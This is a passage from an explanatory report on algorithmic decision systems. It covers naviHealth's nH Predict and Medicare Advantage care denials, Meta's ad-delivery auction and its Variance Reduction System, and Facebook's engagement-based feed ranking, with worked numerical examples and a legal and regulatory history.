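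A forecast like this is an average, so it can be accurate overall without being right for any one patient. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 15 and 25 days, an average of 16.7. If the insurer stops paying for all of them after day 17, the third patient loses eight days of care and the other two gain nothing. The average stay falls to 14 days, and a model retrained on these stays would forecast 14 days for the next patient, even though patients' needs had not changed. It is not known whether naviHealth's model has drifted in this way. But past stays partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for, so length of stay is an imperfect proxy for need, as cost was in the hospital score.

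In November 2023, the STAT journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported that naviHealth had set a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, according to internal documents. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, that is a margin of about four hours. Former employees said that missing the goal put them at risk of discipline.

The goal's effect depends largely on how managers applied it. If it covered the average of many stays, an employee could let the third patient stay for 25 days because the first had left after 10. That works only if the forecasts are right on average for that employee's patients. An employee whose patients were unusually frail would have to cut stays short or miss the goal.

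### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest answer in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), with sworn statements from two naviHealth executives. The memorandum describes nH Predict as a discharge-planning tool that tells staff roughly when a patient will leave, so they can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time.

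On the company's account, a decision to stop paying for a stay goes through these steps:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses nH Predict to help choose a date for reviewing the case. The coordinator's own clinical judgement has the final say on the date.
2. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records. The coordinator may approve more days but may not deny them.
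3. If the coordinator cannot approve the stay, the case goes to a medical director, who is a licensed physician.
4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict. One criterion is that the patient needs daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide.

NaviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays and about 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks. The company has agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they deny. It says no medical director has ever relied on nH Predict to refuse an admission. But from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-facility admission to a medical director. The company says it has never used the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or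 long-term acute care hospitals, because the model contains only nursing-facility data.

This defence is about who denies care, but the reported target applied earlier, to the staff who decide when to review a stay and whether to refer it. UnitedHealth resisted handing over coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care.

A forecast can affect coverage through the scheduling of reviews, even if the doctors ignore it completely. Suppose a patient needs 24 days of care and each review carries a 10% risk of a mistaken denial. If a coordinator follows a short forecast and reviews the case on days 17, 20 and 23, the patient has a 27% risk of losing coverage too early. With a single review on day 23, the risk is 10%.

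### What the Senate found in company documents

The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The documents mainly concern prior authorization, the insurer's approval before a patient enters a facility, whereas nH Predict is mainly used during the stay.

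UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for facility care after a hospital stay in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Medicare had not tightened its admission criteria, and had relaxed some of them during the pandemic.

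The company was automating its reviews at the time. In early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Minutes of an internal committee recorded "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. In December 2022, another group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. Employees said the aim was to make the correct decision earlier, but the subcommittee suspected that the company cared most about the mistakes that patients would contest.

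Neither of these systems was nH Predict, but that tool does appear in a January 2022 presentation. According to the presentation's notes, a coordinator completes nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the algorithm made admission decisions.

The most direct evidence of a commercial choice comes from CVS, which calculated in a 2019 presentation that refusing requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million the year before. CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits because it approved too many cases the company wanted to deny. A 2022 presentation said that CVS had put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS told the subcommittee that its technologies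 could not issue final denials.

### Denial rates in June 2024

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests for care that 19 large insurers handled in June 2024. According to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the three biggest insurers denied inpatient rehabilitation and long-term hospital care more often than most competitors. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of inpatient rehabilitation requests, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. The 19 insurers together issued about 10,500 such denials that month, TechTarget reported.

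Nursing-facility denials were rarer but were usually overturned when appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that the insurers denied 12% of requests, that patients or their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and that the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7%, according to a letter from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published. The first stage of appeal goes back to the insurer, so most of these reversals were insurers overturning their own decisions.

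NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and more than a third of the others, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. NaviHealth works for several insurers, so its figures are not for UnitedHealthcare alone.

| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied by all 19 insurers | 12% | 54% | 65% |
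| Denied by naviHealth | 14% | 68% | 73% |
| Appealed denials reversed, all insurers | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| nH Predict's role in admissions, according to UnitedHealth | Reports run until May 2023 | None | None |

A representative of the insurers told InsuranceNewsNet (*Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*) that the reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of these facilities. Mary Beth Donahue, who leads a Medicare Advantage advocacy group, told MedCity News (2026) that the data were out of date. She said insurers had eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. Neither point explains why UnitedHealthcare reversed almost every nursing-facility denial that patients challenged.

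### The tool, the contractor and its targets

UnitedHealth says it stopped running nH Predict reports for nursing-facility admissions a year before the June 2024 denials and had never run them for inpatient rehabilitation. If so, the tool caused none of those denials, and something else must explain why naviHealth denied 68% of the inpatient rehabilitation requests it handled. Possible explanations include a strict reading of Medicare's criteria, naviHealth's instructions to its reviewers, and the mix of patients.

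The timing of nursing facility denials supports the same conclusion. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of admission requests in 2022, when staff were still running the reports, and 12.9% in June 2024, after they had stopped. If the reports had been causing many of the denials, the rate should have fallen. The comparison is rough because it sets one month against a whole year, and because Medicare ended its pandemic waivers and introduced stricter rules for insurers in between. But the rate was only 1.4% in 2019, the year the company began running the reports.

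The contractor is a more likely cause of the rise in admission denials, though the evidence is circumstantial. UnitedHealthcare moved more of this work to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was naviHealth's first full year of managing it. In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14% of nursing-facility requests, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. The gap was wider for nursing-home residents who needed a higher level of care. NaviHealth denied their requests nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did, according to the senators' letter. HHS OIG did not establish why naviHealth's denial rates were higher.

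These figures count refusals to admit patients, but nH Predict is now used only after admission. They therefore can't test the central accusation against it, that its forecasts determine when payment for a stay ends. A test would compare the forecast with the date of denial for thousands of patients, before and after the 1% target. If denials clustered around the forecast date only after staff were given the target, that would be evidence that the target contributed. In July 2026 the senators asked UnitedHealthcare for some of the necessary data, including how long patients had stayed when they were notified that coverage would end.

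### How many denials are wrong

The families' complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model "has a 90% error rate", as Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reported. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and patients appealed only a few denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was unreasonable. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver told the journalist Patrick Connole that a billing error or a change in the patient's condition can lead to a reversal.

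The inspector general measured the error rate more directly by reviewing a sample of prior authorization requests that insurers denied in 2019. Under Medicare's rules, 13% of them should have been approved. The sample covered all kinds of care, and facility care after a hospital stay was among the types most likely to be wrongly denied. The sample also predates most of the increase at UnitedHealthcare, so the rate for nursing facilities today may be higher.

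A low rate of appeals has another consequence, which is that most mistakes go uncorrected. If patients appeal a share a of wrong denials, and a share r of those appeals succeeds, the share of wrong denials that stands is:

1 − a × r

With 12% of mistaken denials appealed and 80% of those appeals successful, the share of mistakes that nobody reverses is 1 − 0.12 × 0.80, or about 90%. The similarity to the figure in the complaint is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of appeals that patients win.

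At the June 2024 rates for nursing facilities, with 18% of denials appealed and 95% of appeals successful, 83% of wrong denials would stand. Both calculations use the rates for all denials, because nobody knows the rates for wrong denials alone. If patients appealed 36% of wrong denials, twice the overall rate, about 66% would still stand.

By the same arithmetic, appeals do little to discourage denials. If 83% of all nursing-facility denials stand and each one saves $12,743, an insurer saves about $10,560 on average for every denial it issues. If it granted every appeal, it would still save about $10,450. These estimates assume traditional Medicare's prices and home care for everyone refused, and they leave out the cost of reviews and of patients who return to hospital. Under these assumptions, an insurer can reverse 99.7% of appealed denials and still have little financial reason to issue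 fewer denials.

### The Lokken case

The families of two deceased UnitedHealthcare members filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023 as a proposed class action on behalf of everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied through nH Predict. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Morbey et al., 2026) says that the company stopped paying for stays after about 8 to 19 days, and alleges that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the tool's recommendations.

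In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The remaining two are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealthcare states in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians make its coverage decisions, and the court will consider whether the company kept that promise. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims are limited to breaches of those documents.

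The profit motive is therefore a minor issue in the case. UnitedHealth Group argues that "profit maximization" is normal business activity and cannot prove bad faith. On that view, the plaintiffs could lose even if they showed that UnitedHealth denied care to save money, as long as a physician made each decision.

The company used the same argument to resist requests for its financial records and for documents about its purchase of naviHealth. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to comply with at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. She later extended the deadline for producing the records to April 29 because there were so many, some nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over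 AI claim denial*.

In April 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers widened the dispute by suggesting that UnitedHealth had won inflated payments by telling Medicare to expect more care than it meant to provide. UnitedHealth Group called this baseless and invoked the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not award damages by second-guessing a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had raised this defence too late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company raise it on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). In August, the lawyers had not questioned any witnesses under oath, and the trial was more than 18 months away. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place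 of a doctor.

### Rules on automated denials

Medicare tightened its rules for private plans from January 2024. An insurer may refuse care in a particular type of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. It may apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a February 2024 memo, Medicare added that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

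California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. These state laws do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

Requiring a human to make the final decision would also change little at naviHealth if its doctors already do so. The harder problem is that doctors and nurses may feel pressure to agree with the software. The subcommittee recommended that Medicare extend its rules to prevent predictive tools from having undue influence on reviewers, and that it audit insurers whose denial rates jump. HHS OIG asked Medicare to collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor involved. These data would reveal a pattern like naviHealth's much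 sooner. Medicare neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation.

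## Who sees a job advert: Meta's ad auction

Someone who never sees a job advert does not know they missed it, whereas a patient whose insurer stops paying for rehabilitation gets a notice and can appeal. On Facebook and Instagram, the advertiser chooses a target audience (targeting), and software run by Meta, which owns both platforms, picks who in that audience sees the advert (delivery). Researchers have repeatedly found that delivery favours one sex or race even when the advertiser asked for a balanced audience.

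Advertisers come to Meta for clicks and sales, so the company has a strong incentive to predict who will click or buy. Meta said that a new prediction model had raised click-through rates by 12% and conversions, meaning purchases and other actions advertisers want, by 18.9% (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*).

### How the auction picks an audience

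Whenever there is room to show a user an advert, Meta runs an auction among all the adverts that target that user. The one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score rates the advert's images and text. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses their bid for each user. Meta therefore controls all three terms, and advertisers don't see any of them.

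Suppose an employer bids $10 per click on an advert that has no quality score. Meta predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click, so the advert is worth $0.12 for a man and $0.10 for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth $0.11 for a man and $0.13 for a woman, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, although it targeted both.

| | Employer's advert: men / women | Best rival: men / women | Who sees the job |
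|---|---|---|---|
| The example | $0.12 / $0.10 | $0.11 / $0.13 | Men only |
| Equal rivals | $0.12 / $0.10 | $0.11 / $0.11 | Men only |
| Equal action rates | $0.12 / $0.12 | $0.11 / $0.13 | Men only |
| Equal rivals and action rates | $0.12 / $0.12 | $0.11 / $0.11 | Everyone |

Either difference is enough to stop women from seeing the advert. A gap of 0.2 percentage points in click rate can do this because the auction gives the whole slot to whichever advert is ahead, however small the lead. In practice, the competing adverts vary from one user to the next, so the skew is usually only partial.

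### Three causes of skew

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list three main causes: predicted relevance, competition for expensive audiences, and real differences in how often groups engage with an advert.

Relevance and engagement both affect the auction through the action rate. Suppose men click on a job advert 1.2% of the time, and the model predicts that women will click 1.0% of the time. If women would also click 1.2% of the time, and the model underestimates this because it was trained on data from years when similar adverts went to men, the employer loses good applicants. If women would click only 1.0% of the time, the prediction is right, and showing the advert equally to men and women brings fewer clicks. A thousand showings to men bring 12 clicks, while 500 to men and 500 to women bring 11.

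The competition to show women adverts has nothing to do with the job itself. The rival advert worth $0.13 might come from a shop that sells to women, and the shop's willingness to pay raises the price of showing women any other advert. A woman who misses the job advert as a result is harmed by a sale between Meta and the shop, in which she had no part.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found this effect in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. They intended the advert to reach men and women equally, but more men saw it. Corpus and Koenecke recount that women were more expensive to reach because more advertisers were competing for them. A system that buys the cheapest views will produce this result even if it predicts nothing about women's interest in science.

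In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed paired adverts to isolate the platform's own judgement of relevance. They ran two adverts under the same conditions, so that prices and the mix of people online affected both equally, and compared who saw each one. Bodybuilding adverts went to an audience that was more than 80% male. Sehgal and Svirsky report in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) that makeup adverts went to women even when the target audience was a list of random American phone numbers with no other targeting.

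The campaign group Global Witness posted real job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advert and 75% for the pilot advert, while women made up 95% for the nursery nurse advert and 77% for the psychologist advert. If the only cause were that women cost more to reach, all four adverts should have reached more men than women. The group's figures cannot show how much of the remaining skew came from accurate predictions of who would click and how much from stereotyped ones.

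The same thing can happen to a public advertiser with no profit motive. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google Ads to promote grants and advice for people starting businesses. The agency wanted an audience that was half women, partly because women own only 39% of American businesses, but Google consistently delivered more of the adverts to users it had labelled male.

### Testing for race

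Audits by race are harder because Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used public voter records to build audiences in which half the people were White and lived in one set of regions, and the other half were Black and lived in another. Meta reports where viewers live, so the researchers could infer race from region.

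They then advertised colleges in pairs, one for-profit and one public. For-profit colleges in the United States have historically recruited Black students heavily, and some leave their graduates worse off financially. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges, compared with 14% at public ones. The researchers chose colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time degrees online, so that location and qualifications would matter less. One pair was Strayer University (79% Black students) and Colorado State University (7%).

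Meta showed the for-profit college's advert to relatively more Black users when both adverts used neutral images, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. The skew increased when the researchers used images like those the colleges use. They suspect the system learns from past recruitment and gives a Black user a high relevance score for a for-profit college because other Black users responded to one. They could not check this because Meta does not release the scores. Some of the difference may also come from how familiar users are with each college.

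Sehgal and Svirsky instead studied which of an advertiser's own adverts gets the money. They ran Instagram adverts for wedding photographers, using matched photographs of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned models. Some pairs differed only in skin tone, which the researchers had edited. Among 34,419 viewers, 23.1% liked the adverts with lighter-skinned models and 20.7% those with darker-skinned models.

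The researchers also tried Meta's budget optimisation tool, which moves money towards the adverts that get more engagement. With the tool off, Meta spent $124.52 on adverts showing lighter-skinned models and $124.40 on those showing darker-skinned models. With it on, Meta spent $159.43 and $89.70. The adverts with lighter-skinned models had about 12% more likes and received 78% more spending.

The researchers preregistered the main experiment but not this part of the study, which was exploratory. The tool also favoured wider shots over close-ups, although the wider shots got fewer likes per view, so likes alone cannot explain how it shifted the budget. In a separate round in which Meta said it could not optimise the audience, darker-skinned models still got fewer likes. Viewers' preferences therefore probably caused part of the original gap, which the budget tool then magnified.

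### The argument that relevance serves users

Meta has acknowledged that delivery can differ between groups without any demographic targeting. On its AI blog, Meta (2023) said that "people's interests or activity" could affect how adverts are distributed. The company uses such information to make adverts more relevant, so that users see more of what interests them and less spam, and advertisers waste less money.

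Sehgal and Svirsky's figures give a rough idea of the benefit of audience optimisation. About 22% of viewers liked the adverts in the main experiment, compared with only 12% in the round without it. The second round also differed in other ways, such as running 1,200 adverts across all 50 states, but the gap is large. A small employer with $20 to spend has good reason to want its advert shown to people who will respond.

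The argument is weaker for jobs than for running shoes. The estimated action rate is a proxy for what a user would gain from seeing an advert, but a poor one when the gain is large and the user is unlike most people in her group. A woman who would make an excellent mechanic might be less likely than the average man to click on an advert for a mechanic's job, yet gain far more from seeing it. If the system rarely shows these adverts to women, it collects little evidence that could correct its estimate.

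*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes that platforms ask users which economic opportunities they want to hear about, instead of relying on the platforms' own measure of relevance. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping it for everything else.

The auction produces a disparity between groups more than a bias in Meta's favour. Meta has no evident reason to prefer that men see job adverts, but it does have a reason to sell each slot to the advert with the highest value. In the example, giving the woman's slot to the employer would replace an advert worth $0.13 with one worth $0.10, and someone would have to cover the $0.03 difference.

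### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts and settled at the same time. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. It also paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the law allowed, but denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022).

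Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for housing adverts in January 2023. It voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts that October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), a post by the company's vice president of civil rights.

The system compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions (showings of any advert) that the target audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for this particular advert. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

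Variance = ½ · Σ |eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g)|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of the advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. About a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The employer whose advert went only to men would have a variance of 50%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

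The settlement does not require every advert to be balanced. It sets coverage targets, the share of housing adverts whose variance must stay below a limit:

| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

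When an advert drifts away from its eligible audience, the system applies a multiplier to the bid. In the job example, a multiplier of 1.4 for women would raise the advert's value from $0.10 to $0.14, enough to beat the $0.13 rival. A multiplier of 0.9 for men would lower its value from $0.12 to $0.108, and men would stop seeing it too. (The real system does not look up a user's sex or race at this point, but works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance.)

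Both adjustments bring the two groups closer together, but the second does so without giving any woman a better chance of seeing the job advert. Researchers call this levelling down, which means achieving fairness by reducing the better-off group's access to the level of the worse-off group's. The coverage targets do not rule this out.

### What the system did to access

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same advert with and without it. They switched the system on by labelling the advert as housing. The six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours, with an audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They repeated the test three times for each advert and each of two characteristics, giving 36 pairs.

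The system reduced variance. Without it, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to test race. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of the 18 other pairs even without the system, so there was less to correct.

These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery of the adverts run with the system on. This meant those adverts were bound to look fairly close to the target. The raw figures are still persuasive, since in all three repetitions the hair-product advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

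However, the system reduced the average number of people who saw an advert by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it, an effect known as levelling down. In a fifth pair, the number fell substantially in one group and the other group did not make up the difference. The two copies of each advert ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so different rival bidders could account for some of the gap in any pair.

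The settlement also measures impressions, not people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Small adverts count as much as large ones. Using data on about 33,000 political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could exempt the largest adverts, which made up 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 81% target for race. They had no evidence that Meta does this, but recommended that the outside reviewer check.

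That reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, recalculates variance and coverage from figures that Meta supplies. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse gets no information on costs and runs no test adverts, so it could confirm that Meta met the targets and still miss the fall in reach.

The correction was much weaker for job adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as employment or credit instead of housing, its audience was 55–60% Black, close to the result with no label. Meta had to meet court-supervised targets for housing, but it had extended the system to jobs and credit by choice and had no such targets there. Since Meta said it was using the same system in all three areas, the comparison suggests that the binding targets led to the stronger correction for housing, although only one advert was tested.

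### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns generally reached more people in all four categories they measured (Black users, White users, men and women) and cost less per person.

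Splitting a budget equally between groups does not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. In the job example, suppose the employer has $1,430 and pays just enough to beat the best rival, 11 cents for a man and 13 cents for a woman. With no correction, it buys 13,000 impressions, all for men. With an even split, it buys 6,500 for men and 5,500 for women, or 12,000 in total. An advertiser that includes the more expensive group therefore loses some reach. The researchers showed that Meta could have balanced its audiences more cheaply, but not that it could have done so at no cost, because they compared the split with Meta's system and not with uncorrected adverts.

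Corpus and Koenecke tried a version of the split on the state agency's Google campaign. Google could not assign a sex to some users, and a campaign aimed only at men and women would have excluded them, so the researchers gave these users a share of the budget too. This reduced the skew and limited the extra cost.

Employers on Facebook generally cannot split their budgets like this, because Meta bars them from targeting job adverts by sex in the United States, Canada and certain European countries. Meta could do it for them, since it already estimates race and sex for its own system, but it has little direct financial reason to. An advertiser with a $20 budget pays Meta about $20 either way, so the losses from an inefficient correction fall on the advertiser and on the people who never see the advert. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta share the cost, or at least prevent the system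 from reducing an advert's total impressions.

### After the settlement, and newer rulings

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the targets. The department's record of the case lists five reports from the reviewer, Guidehouse, which updated the last one in December 2024. Meta promised to post further reports on its own page about the system, but as of July 2026 it had posted nothing there since December 2023. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since oversight ended, or in what form.

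European equality bodies have ruled on job adverts. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN. The institute accepted Global Witness's research as enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

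Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor described the hearing in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı. Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation that helped bring the complaint. She said Meta accepted that the algorithm used sex, age, location and interests to decide who saw which adverts. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the research had also shown differences by age.

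France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination on October 10, 2025. It gave Meta three months to respond with measures to fix the problem. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

In the United States, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025 over college adverts. It alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' adverts towards Black users and public colleges' adverts towards White users. Imana and colleagues had found the same pattern the year before. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the lawsuit as the first to challenge Meta over education adverts and one of the few that are only about how adverts are delivered.

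The court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Yvonne Williams called the group's main claim "archetypal". At that stage a court must assume the allegations are true, so the order establishes only that the case can proceed. A company can violate the provisions of the District's consumer protection law that she cited without intending to mislead anyone.

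Meta had objected that the complaint did not include the number of Black users in the District who saw for-profit college adverts, or the number who enrolled and did worse as a result. Outsiders would struggle to find the first number, because Meta does not report the race of an advert's viewers. Finding the second would require following people for years after they saw an advert.

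## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Facebook and Instagram show adverts between posts from friends, groups and publishers, and software decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Meta sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it earns more when people visit often and stay longer. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning countable actions such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent watching. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what a post is worth to its reader, because people comment on posts that infuriate them as well as posts they enjoy.

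### From predictions to a ranking

When a user opens the app, the platform predicts how likely that user is to take each kind of action on each available post. It multiplies every chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

Score = Σ weight(action) × predicted chance(action)

In April 2023, Twitter's formula for ranking tweets used ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). A model trained on past behaviour predicts the chance of each type of engagement, as in Meta's ad auction, but people at the company choose how much weight each type gets.

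Suppose a feed has two posts to rank. A friend's photo of a new puppy has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. A post attacking a politician has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 6% chance of an angry-face reaction. A like is worth 1 point and a comment 30. If an angry reaction is worth 5, the puppy photo scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 and the attack scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.65. The table shows the scores under the weights that Facebook gave the angry reaction at different times, with everything else unchanged.

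| Weight of an angry reaction | Puppy | Attack | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2017) | 0.50 | 0.65 | Attack |
| 4 (2018) | 0.50 | 0.59 | Attack |
| 1.5 (2020) | 0.50 | 0.44 | Puppy |
| 0 (from September 2020) | 0.50 | 0.35 | Puppy |

The order reverses at a weight of 2.5, although the predictions are the same in every row.

### Facebook's 2018 overhaul

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

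Facebook also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, Wall Street Journal). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In a training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" to users and then gave the business case: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

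Facebook built a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to KEYT, a California television station, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what they valued and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

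In tests that August, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

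These accounts come from people with a stake in the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own attacks. Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. But the company's data scientists had their own evidence, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

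### The angry reaction

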